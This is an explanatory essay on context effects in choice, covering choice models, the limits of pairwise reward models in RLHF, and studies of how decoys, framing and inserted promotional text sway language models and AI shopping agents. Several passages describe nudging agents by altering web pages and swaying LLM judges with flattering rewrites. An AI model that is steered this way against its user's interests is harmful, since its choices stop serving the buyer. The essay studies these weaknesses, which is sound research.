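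This is an extreme similarity effect, but it can occur without context swaying anyone. Half the commuters may always drive, while the others board whichever bus comes first. A planner can correct the forecast by modelling the choice in two steps, first car or bus and then which bus. She can also use a random utility model in which the worth of the two buses rises and falls together, so that on any morning when one beats the car, the other does too. In both models, an option's worth doesn't depend on what else is available.

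No random utility model can reproduce an attraction effect that breaks regularity, so modelling one requires letting an option's score depend on the other options in the set.

### Putting context back

In 1977 the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues described a universal logit, which replaces the fixed score *v(j)* with a utility that can differ in every set. It can fit any pattern of choices, so it predicts nothing about a new set until someone restricts it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, restrict it by splitting the utility of option *j* into parts:

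utility of *j* in *S* = *j*'s own score + effect of each other option on *j* + effect of each pair of other options on *j* + effects of larger groups

An attraction effect appears as a positive effect of the decoy on the target. A compromise effect appears as a positive effect of two extreme options together on the one between them. In the bus example, each bus lowers the other's utility by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This halves each bus's strength and leaves the car's at 1, which gives the correct shares.

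The shares would be the same if the two buses together raised the car's utility by 0.69 instead. Choices show only how one option's utility changes relative to another's, so a model like this cannot show whether a decoy makes its target more attractive or the competitor less attractive.

With 20 options, each option's utility has more than 500,000 parts. DeepHalo uses a neural network, a model that learns a formula from data by adjusting many numbers, so it doesn't have to estimate each part separately. Each layer of the network summarises the whole set and uses the summary to adjust every option. In the basic design, one layer captures how single options affect each other, and each further layer adds the effects of groups with one more member. Researchers can therefore limit how complicated the effects are by limiting the number of layers.

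Zhang and colleagues tested the network on five sets of real choices. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, measured on choices held back from training.

| Choices | Number | Logit | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings at one hotel | 2,310 | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips, San Francisco area | 3,157 | 17.8% | 21.7% |
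| Trips to work, San Francisco area | 5,029 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Trips in London | 81,086 | 42.1% | 52.6% |
| Hotels on Expedia, a travel site | 275,609 | 7.2% | 8.0% |

DeepHalo did better every time, but these gains overstate the importance of context. For London and Expedia, the models also used information such as cost, travel time and star ratings, which a simple logit handles crudely. RUMnet, a random-utility neural network that ignores context, reached 50.5 percent for London and 7.6 percent for Expedia. Most of the improvement in London therefore came from treating the options and the travellers more flexibly, and context could explain only the remaining 2 points or so.

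In the other three tests, the models used only information about which options were available, so differences between people could look like context effects. For example, a household without a car cannot drive to the shops, and it may also have chosen to live near a bus stop. The absence of driving as an option then helps to predict bus use without having influenced anybody. Whatever their cause, the patterns seem fairly simple. For the shopping trips, a version of the model limited to the effects of one or two other options fitted almost exactly as well as the full one.

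### How much data a flexible model needs

Earlier research on gambles suggests that flexible models need more data. In a 2015 competition, entrants had to predict how people would choose between pairs of gambles, using data on 90 other pairs. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than the psychological theories.

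Peterson and colleagues then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe how the team turned theories into neural networks. One network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function for money. Another could also learn how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory. A value-based network could learn any way of valuing a gamble, but it had to value each gamble separately. A context-dependent network took both gambles as input at once.

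When trained on all the data, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. But a model that mixed the classic theories did as well as the network and learned much faster. Every choice was between two gambles, so "context" here means only the other gamble, and the study did not test decoys.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the Bradley–Terry formula to learn what people like. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The developers collect many such choices and train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They adjust it to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

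−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the reward model is a two-option logit. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but makes the same assumption about choice.

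Pairwise comparisons leave out information that choices from a larger set would reveal. Suppose judges split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, in which case nobody would pick B from all three. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, in which case a third would pick B. The pairwise data are the same in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers equal scores. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that when judges differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among them, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers. Even with a single judge, no number of comparisons between A and B will show whether C acts as a decoy for A.

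Leaving context out can matter even though a chatbot usually gives its user only one answer, because the judge chose that answer after reading it next to a rival. The judge may have chosen it because the rival was curt or because the preferred answer came first, and the score does not record the reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who judge ambiguous or value-laden answers may make up a preference on the spot. Some of the resulting variation reflects a real weighing of considerations. But some judges may have no view, and others may be responding to wording or order, which the reward model should not learn. Standard choice models do not separate these cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a test of whether judges notice when experimenters secretly swap their recorded choices, and warns that current safeguards do not address the effects of how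 developers collect preferences.

### When no set of scores fits

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a* must therefore multiply to 1.

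Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example of preferences that no scores can fit. Judges prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, each time by two to one. For scores to fit, the three odds would have to multiply to 1, but they multiply to 8. Scores can also fail when preferences don't run in a circle. In an invented example that Zhang and colleagues use, people split evenly between Pepsi and 7-Up and between Coke and 7-Up, but choose Pepsi over Coke 98 percent of the time. The even splits require all three drinks to have the same score, but then people would choose Pepsi over Coke only half the time. The pattern arises because people first decide whether they want a cola, and those who do nearly always take Pepsi if they can.

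Developers can still fit the model to such data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted scores are the ones closest to the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Although the formula ignores context, the scores therefore depend on which answers the developers chose to compare. In the circular example, equal numbers of comparisons give three equal scores. But if the developers never compare *c* with *a*, the fitted scores fall by 0.69 from *a* to *b* and again from *b* to *c*. The model then predicts that *a* will beat *c* 80 percent of the time, although judges would choose *a* only 33 percent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that the data do not determine outside the comparisons they cover.

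A more detailed model does not remove the problem. Reward models convert each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. If the list is short, different answers can have the same list and must then get the same score. A longer list separates them, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose more circular preferences, which no score can fit. In tests that included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest for lists of medium length.

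If a longer list contains everything in a shorter one, a model can ignore the extra numbers, so the best possible fit cannot get worse. Any rise in the error must come from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting. A firmer conclusion is that as descriptions improve, inconsistency among the preferences accounts for more of the remaining error.

### One person's preferences and a group's

In Dong and colleagues' set-up, each judge has a consistent set of scores, and circular preferences appear only when the judges' preferences are pooled. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that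 such a cycle must exist if no answer beats every other by a majority. The converse does not hold, because one answer can beat all the others while those others form a cycle among themselves.

A new option can change a group's ranking even if nobody changes their mind. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed this with five imaginary people choosing between colours. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green becomes available, the first two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. All five still rank red and blue in the same order as before.

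The researchers rely on an earlier proof that a standard reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does in elections, which here amounts to ranking them by their average share of wins:

| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

Red now comes first because it always beats green. To check this in practice, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. After standard RLHF, the model nearly always answered "blue" when the data covered two colours and "red" when the data covered three.

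They also tried a method based on maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that no other assignment beats it on average in majority comparisons. An answer that beats all the others gets a probability of 1. The model trained this way nearly always answered "blue" in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle like that of Ana, Bob and Carla, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with standard RLHF settled arbitrarily on green.

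The experiment used one question with three one-word answers, so it illustrates the mathematics but gives little evidence of how often the problem affects real chatbots. People could also disagree about whether red is the wrong answer. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last, so someone looking for a compromise might choose red. But red wins only because green was included, so a developer could change the result by choosing which answers to compare.

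Maximal lotteries address this pooling problem, but not context effects within one person. If seeing green made Carla prefer red to blue, the counts that go into the lottery would change too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues themselves question whether showing people pairs of sentences is enough to learn what they prefer. A network like DeepHalo can detect that choice shares shift with the set of options, but the shift may come only from pooling people with different tastes.

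### When one score is enough

A context-independent model is good enough if its errors would not change the decision that depends on it. A planner can use a logit to forecast next year's traffic if people will have roughly the same options as in her data, because the scores already reflect the usual context. She should not use it to forecast what happens when a near-copy of an existing service opens. She can check for context effects by comparing choices from small and large sets of options, or by checking whether the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1, as the model implies.

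Reward models are safest when one answer is clearly better, as when only one of two sums is correct. Farmer and colleagues found that decoys lost their influence as the gap between two options grew, and a small bias in the comparison will rarely reverse a large preference. Developers should also want each answer to a question of fact scored separately, since its accuracy does not depend on the other answers. The risk is greater for close judgments about tone, tact or politics.

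A model that leaves context out also needs less data. With 20 options, a logit without other information has 19 free scores to estimate, while modeling how each option affects each of the others can require 380 more estimates. On the hotel bookings, with 1,845 training choices, DeepHalo's extra flexibility gained only about one percentage point. Even simple scores require the right comparisons, and Pukdee and colleagues show that learning is faster when preferences are clear and when chains of comparisons connect the answers well. Separate scores are also convenient in training, because a reward model can score a new answer without comparing it with anything.

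Judging answers separately may also make the judgements harder to manipulate. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using language models as judges. They had another model rewrite the answer a judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the answers in pairs, but in only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

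Part of this advantage may come from a coarse scoring scale. In a related test with answers that followed their instructions equally well, separate scores were tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, while judges comparing pairs called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent. The tied scores were correct, but a scale that gives so many answers the same score will probably also miss some real differences. The answers in the 35 percent test were also open-ended, so nobody could verify that the rewriting had left their quality unchanged.

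How much context to include also depends on what the model is for. A shop that wants to predict sales should include the effects of decoys, and it could then use the model to find the decoy that best sells its most profitable bicycle. A service that wants to recommend bicycles customers will be happy with might estimate the same effects to remove them, then rank the bicycles by the scores that remain. But it would have to decide which effects to remove, because some reflect things people care about. Sen's dinner guest declines the last apple to be polite, and a model that treated every effect of context as a bias would recommend that he take it.

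## How do AI systems respond to frames and decoys?

Most of the AI systems that people ask to compare laptops, grade essays or buy groceries are language models, which process the request, the options and any sales talk as one text. Any part of that text can affect the model's choice. In contrast, when a reward model scores each answer separately, a rival answer cannot change the score.

AI systems are in one way easier to study than people. A language model can start each conversation without any memory of the last, so a researcher can ask the same model two versions of a question and compare the answers.

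### Buying for pleasure or for use

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 language models on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They used 100 products, including chef's knives and dish soap, each in five versions from budget to luxury. They paired neighbouring versions and showed each pair in both orders.

In the neutral condition, the shopper said only that she needed the product. In the others, she added a cue suggesting either pleasure or practical use. The cues covered why she was shopping, what kind of web page she was on, how she was paying, whether the purchase was a treat, and what she was thinking about as she shopped. She then asked the model which option to choose.

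All 12 models chose the premium product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The effect was largest when the shopper called the purchase a treat rather than a practical choice, which raised premium choices by 248 percent. Paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account raised them by 36 percent. The models already leaned towards the premium product without a cue, so most of the gap came from the practical cues reducing premium choices.

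Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the models shift for the same reason as people. They tested a theory in which a shopper first decides what kind of purchase she is making, by comparing it with past ones. In a farm shop, jam may seem like a treat, so she pays more attention to quality. In a convenience store it is a staple, and she pays more attention to price. She buys the fancy jar if:

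(weight on quality) × (difference in quality) > (weight on price) × (difference in price)

If a pleasure cue changes these weights as the theory predicts, a higher premium price should deter the shopper less and better quality should attract her more. To test this, the researchers raised the premium price in steps up to double and separately varied the premium product's description, which brought the total to about 140,000 questions. Doubling the premium product's relative price cut its share of the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised that share by 44 points.

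The cues, however, usually did not change these responses as the theory predicts. Ten of the models provided the answer probabilities needed for this analysis, giving 50 combinations of model and cue. The pleasure cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 percent of these combinations. Both shifts went against the prediction in 12 percent, and one did in the other 62 percent. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, about a quarter of the combinations would fit the theory by chance.

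Other results fit the theory better. The researchers put eight example purchases before a question that had no cue of its own. When all eight examples were about pleasure, models chose the premium product 74 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when all eight were practical. Cues affected choices most when the product was neither an obvious treat nor an obvious staple, and when the model had been nearly undecided. Decoys likewise affect people most when they are nearly indifferent.

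Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people make these decisions through different mechanisms. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because no human participants answered the same questions.

More capable models did not consistently show the smaller context effects we would expect if limited mental capacity caused them. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smallest. But the largest Gemma 3 model responded about three times as strongly as the smallest, and the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded more than the largest Qwen 3 model. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason step by step before answering did not reduce the effect, and in two of the four it made the effect larger.

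### What the buyer reveals

Responding to these cues need not be a mistake, since a good human assistant would also take them into account. The shopper is asking what she should buy, so her aims are what matter, and the model can learn about them only from what she writes. Sun and colleagues say that the cues never mention price or quality, but in one practical cue the shopper wants a replacement "without overpaying", and one pleasure cue describes a page with "quality notes".

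The gift card cue reveals the least about what the shopper wants, because in both versions she keeps whatever she does not spend. It also had the smallest effect, as we would expect if the models were inferring her wishes. The cue about whether the shopper is thinking about using the product or getting the purchase done fits this explanation less well, because it comes close to an instruction but had only a moderate effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that inferences about the user may explain why the most advanced models in their sample responded most strongly.

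The cues are also a borderline case of a context effect, because they describe the shopper and her situation rather than the products. To show that a model had made an error, an experimenter could state exactly what the shopper wants and then add a cue that gives no further information about her preferences.

### What the seller adds

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tests how prices, ratings and persuasive text affect the choices of AI agents, which here means language models that can browse web pages and click buttons. Its software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page before the agent sees it, changes a price or rating or adds a sentence meant to nudge the agent, and records what the agent does. The MIT Media Lab reports more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents in a realistic web shop, with human choices for comparison. These changes shifted the agents' choices by large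 and predictable amounts.

Cherep et al. (2026) tested AI agents on a decision task adapted from one designed for people (*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*). The agents responded to minor cues much more strongly than people did, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning protects AI agents from nudges. The researchers ran 3,600 agents, based on six models, through a simulated online grocery. Each agent bought food for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the shop had already selected one product in each pair, and for others, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents had reasoning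 switched off, and half had it set to high. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so if a nudge had no effect, agents would be expected to choose the promoted product 50 percent of the time.

| Condition | Promoted product chosen, no reasoning | Promoted product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

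On average, reasoning made agents less likely to keep the shop's selection and slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label, but models differed widely. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the selected product 48 percent of the time instead of 84 percent, so the shop's selection had essentially no effect. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning followed the label 99 percent of the time instead of 91 percent.

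Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work without making agents more robust. But a shopper who thought harder might change in the same way, ignoring a preselected box and following a customer satisfaction label, because customer satisfaction is evidence of the food's quality, while a preselected box is little evidence of it.

The agents also responded more strongly than people did in the earlier experiment that the researchers adapted. People know which milk they like, but the agents' instructions included nothing about anyone's tastes. The agents had so little reason to prefer either product that even a weak nudge could decide their choice, so a share close to 100 percent does not show that a nudge is strong.

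In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured influence on models' choices in money. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a promotional sentence to one. They then raised the promoted product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence was worth. The full study had 113,472 trials with seven models, covering headphones and coffee machines.

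In six of the conditions, models chose the promoted product at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, which made the promotional sentences seem equally powerful, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. For $100 headphones, an increase of less than $2 would offset the weakest sentence, while it would take about $21 to offset the strongest. Halimeh and colleagues did not test the satisfaction label in the grocery experiment against a price difference, so its effect might be as small or as large as these.

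Most of the sentences made claims that could be evidence of quality, such as an expert's recommendation or a large number of sales. In one pair, the first product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the second's said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. The positive wording offset one of the largest price increases in the study, although at equal prices models chose it less often than a product described as nearly sold out. This is a clearer framing effect than the others because both descriptions imply the same return rate.

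Sellers may already be adapting to AI buyers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They measured how much a listing's text helped predict whether an AI model would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by more than 40 percent of the maximum possible increase. In a study with human readers, the text had become little or no better at predicting people's decisions.

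The rise suggests that AI agents will increasingly read product descriptions that have changed in ways people barely notice. It does not mean that the new text makes AI models more likely to select a product, because text can also make a rejection easier to predict. Sellers may have copied successful listings without thinking about AI.

### Moral questions asked in different words

In shopping experiments, researchers could in principle use the buyer's aims to judge which answer is best. Moral dilemmas often have no such standard, so researchers mostly check whether a model's answers are consistent.

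In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that language models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on how someone phrased the question. For example, a model that always answered "no" would advise a woman to stay silent if she asked whether she should report a colleague, but to report him if she asked whether she should stay silent.

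The tendency to favour inaction may reflect a principle that many people accept, such as that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But no moral principle can justify answering "no" to both versions of the woman's question, because the two answers contradict each other.

The same tendency might explain a result on university admissions that Buecheler and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4 admitted 78 percent of candidates when the prompt was about rejecting them and 37.5 percent when it was about admitting them. If the prompts were yes-or-no questions, a model that often outputs "no" would produce this pattern, because a "no" to rejecting a candidate means admitting her.

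In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each in ten ways. They then described specific cases and counted how often the model's choice followed the same principle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frequencies for the general questions and the specific cases differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

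Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, which is a factual question about other people. In the matching case, the model must imagine being Peter and say which of two women he likes. Someone could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer woman. In another case, a car must hit two people, rather than one, to save five. A person can accept sacrificing one but not two without contradicting herself.

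The comparison shows that a model's general statement is a poor guide to what it will choose in a particular case. But to show a framing effect, researchers would have to keep the case the same and change only the wording.

### Decoys among products

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) gave language models the test that Huber, Payne and Puto used in 1982. Some prompts offered two comparable products, and others added a dominated decoy. The study's main finding was that instruction tuning, the training that turns a program that continues text into one that follows requests, can strengthen a model's biases. Sun and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may also cancel some of the consistency that larger models would otherwise gain.

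In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects in several GPT models. The effects depended on the third option's position in a somewhat different way than they do in people. Context still affected the models' answers when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a choice, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

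In an earlier study, Halimeh and colleagues, including Kevin Bösch, who also worked on the grocery experiment, tested decoys on agents that operate web pages. They report that decoys systematically influenced which products the agents chose. The effect therefore also occurs when an agent has to find the options on a page and click on one, not only when a short written question sets out all the options.

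These results do not show that models respond to decoys for the same reason as people. Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up the pattern of human choices without the process that produces it. They could also have learned the attraction effect from descriptions of it, since psychologists have published the classic examples many times.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a language model can predict how a particular person will respond. They made copies of real people by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, including one on attraction and compromise effects, and compared each person's answers with their copy's.

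Across the studies' 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their copies was only 0.20. On a measure of how close the answers were to people's own, the copies scored 74.8 percent, the same model without any personal information scored 73.4 percent, and random answers scored 62.9 percent. The copies also tended to be more rational than the people they imitated. Such copies would therefore be a poor substitute for human participants in studies of who follows decoys.

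### Questions with a right answer

Decoys can also affect how models judge facts. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) asked people and language models to rate the credibility of web pages about COVID treatments, with and without a decoy page. The decoy affected both, but its effect was more widespread among the models.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a much larger test with a factual standard. The test used Jev, a commercial AI system that gives each option a probability instead of writing an answer. Jev had to classify texts, for example by identifying what a bank customer was asking for in a message. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated most plausible, then added a third. They made 299,463 calls to the system and, for texts where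 both original labels had some support, measured how the odds shifted.

Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two. An unrelated news topic received at most 0.1 percent of the probability on average, yet it typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between identical calls. A label that resembled the wrong answer produced a similarity effect, taking probability mainly from that answer and raising the odds of the correct one by about 10 percent. The researchers also say that their results rule out attraction, but they did not test the attraction effect in its usual form, because they chose the added labels for their resemblance to one of the original two and did not make them clearly worse than it.

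The researchers also tested a verbal version of the red bus/blue bus problem, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label as the blue bus. If Jev treated the two wrong labels as the same answer, the correct label should keep its share and the wrong labels should split the rest evenly.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | |
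| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| An even split predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Jev came closer to the even split than to Luce's rule. Keeping the odds constant, as Luce's rule requires, would have been a mistake here, because rewording a wrong answer should not make the correct one less likely.

Adding one label hardly affected accuracy, which was 85.5 percent with two labels and between 85.3 and 86.1 percent with three. Accuracy fell to 81.4 percent when the researchers added unrelated labels until there were 255, and the odds typically changed by a factor of almost 3.

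Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The other labels had almost no influence on these answers, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev compare the labels. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3 percent with separate questions and 84.9 percent when Jev compared the labels.

On these factual questions, the method that ignored context was more consistent but less accurate. Part of the loss in accuracy may be because Jev is worse at yes-or-no questions than at choosing from a list. Another model, Kev-4B, always scores options separately. With two labels, it did slightly better than Jev on the harder texts (74.7 against 72.9 percent). With 255 labels, most of them unrelated, it did worse (57.8 against 62.7 percent). That suggests comparing options helps more when there are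 many of them, but the two models also differ in other ways.

In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, judges were easier to sway with assertive or flattering rewrites when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately. This is compatible with Jev's result, because comparing answers can help a judge see important differences but can also let irrelevant ones mislead it. Jev's task involved no attempt to make a wrong label look attractive.

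The order of the options can also bias a judge. Buecheler and colleagues found that many models favour whichever product comes first, and they warn that the same bias can distort evaluations in which one AI system judges others. Suppose a judge always picks the first of two answers. If a researcher swaps the order in half of the trials, each answer wins half the time, and the judge appears to rate them equally. Swapping prevents either answer from gaining an unfair advantage overall, but it does not make any single verdict reliable. Reporting the results for each order separately would reveal the bias. Jev, however, showed almost no preference for the first option on average.

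### Fact and value in the same model

None of these studies asks one model both a question of fact and a question of value about the same options. The closest comparison is between Rajput and colleagues and Buecheler and colleagues, who both tested Jev. Most promotional sentences did not sway Jev's choices between products, but the strongest claims about popularity did. When Jev classified texts, every kind of added label changed its odds. These results don't show that Jev is steadier about value than about fact, because one team added sentences and the other added options. The teams also used different units, with one measuring a percentage of the price and the other a change in odds.

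The evidence shows that context can change language models' answers to questions about what is true and about what is better. Without a matched comparison, it doesn't show which kind of question they answer more consistently.

The experiments differ more clearly in whether the researchers could measure mistakes. Rajput and colleagues knew the correct label for every text, so they could measure each method's accuracy and recommend comparing the options to pick an answer, but asking about each one separately to get scores that stay the same from one list to another. The researchers in the product experiments could not count errors this way because they had not specified a buyer whose preferences would make one jar of jam the better choice.

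## Can machines settle the facts and leave the values to people?

If researchers can count a machine's mistakes about facts but not about values, one solution is to let the machine estimate the facts and let a person decide what matters. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes this division of labour. The machine handles prediction, using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. The person handles judgement, working out what each action would be worth in each situation. A bank that knew which payments were fraudulent would block them, but a bank that is unsure also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

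### Combining probabilities and costs

Agrawal and colleagues also discuss radiology, where a program can estimate the chance that a mass in the liver is malignant. Suppose the estimate is 30 percent and the patient has to decide whether to have a biopsy. She could make the mistake of having a benign mass biopsied (a false alarm) or of leaving a malignant one alone (a miss). One patient thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. Another, who is 88 and cares more about staying out of hospital than about living longer, thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad.

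| | Cost if malignant (30%) | Cost if benign (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, biopsy | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| First patient, no biopsy | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Second patient, biopsy | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Second patient, no biopsy | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first patient should have the biopsy and the second should not, although both accept the same estimate. In general, a biopsy has the lower expected cost if:

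probability of malignancy > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The first patient's threshold is 1/10, or 0.1, and the second's is 1/2, or 0.5. The program's estimate of 0.3 falls between them.

Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model to show why prediction and judgement depend on each other. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose value she knows, and a risky one, whose value depends on the situation. In an illustrative case, the safe action is worth 6 and the risky one either 10 or 0. Two situations are equally likely, and in each the risky action has an even chance of being worth 10. She has to think about a situation to find out what the risky action is worth in it.

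| What she knows | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6 |
| Which situation she is in | 6 |
| What the risky action is worth in each situation | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

Prediction alone does not help her here. As far as she can tell, the risky action is worth 5 on average in either situation, so she takes the safe action. Judgement alone helps only in the quarter of cases where the risky action is good in both situations. With both prediction and judgement, she can take the risky action whenever it is worth 10, which is half the time. These figures leave out the effort of thinking, which the model treats as a delay. Prediction reduces that effort too, because she needs to think only about the situation she is in.

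This division of labour could also limit context effects. If the patient says how bad each mistake would be before she sees any treatment options, a decoy among them cannot change her answer. The program can then apply her answer consistently, and doctors can check the program's probabilities against biopsy results.

The model assumes that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues justified this in 2019 by saying that an AI could not infer a person's payoffs, except in rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That is harder to defend now that developers routinely train reward models to estimate what people like. The case for asking people therefore depends more on whether such estimates can capture what a person values, and on whether she should make the decision even if they can.

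### Can anyone report facts without using values?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that even scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Similarly, a program that reports "benign" instead of "a 30 percent chance of malignancy" has applied a threshold, which implies a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

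In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires values, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He proposed that they report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and both a doctor treating children and a vet treating pet monkeys want to use it. If using a bad batch on children is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, the doctor should discard the batch when the chance of live virus is above 0.1 percent. If using it on monkeys is only 19 times as bad, the vet should discard it only above 5 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the doctor should discard the batch and the vet should use it, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Always applying the stricter standard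 would make the vet throw away vaccine that is good enough for her purpose.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and differed greatly from ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without saying how well confirmed they are.

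Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for a program that produces a number. If the chance of malignancy is equally likely to be 20 or 40 percent, the program can report 30 percent without settling on either. But someone still has to decide when to stop collecting evidence, and that depends on the consequences of stopping or continuing. A second scan that could move the estimate only to 20 or 40 percent would not change the decision of either patient above, but it could change the decision of someone whose threshold is 35 percent.

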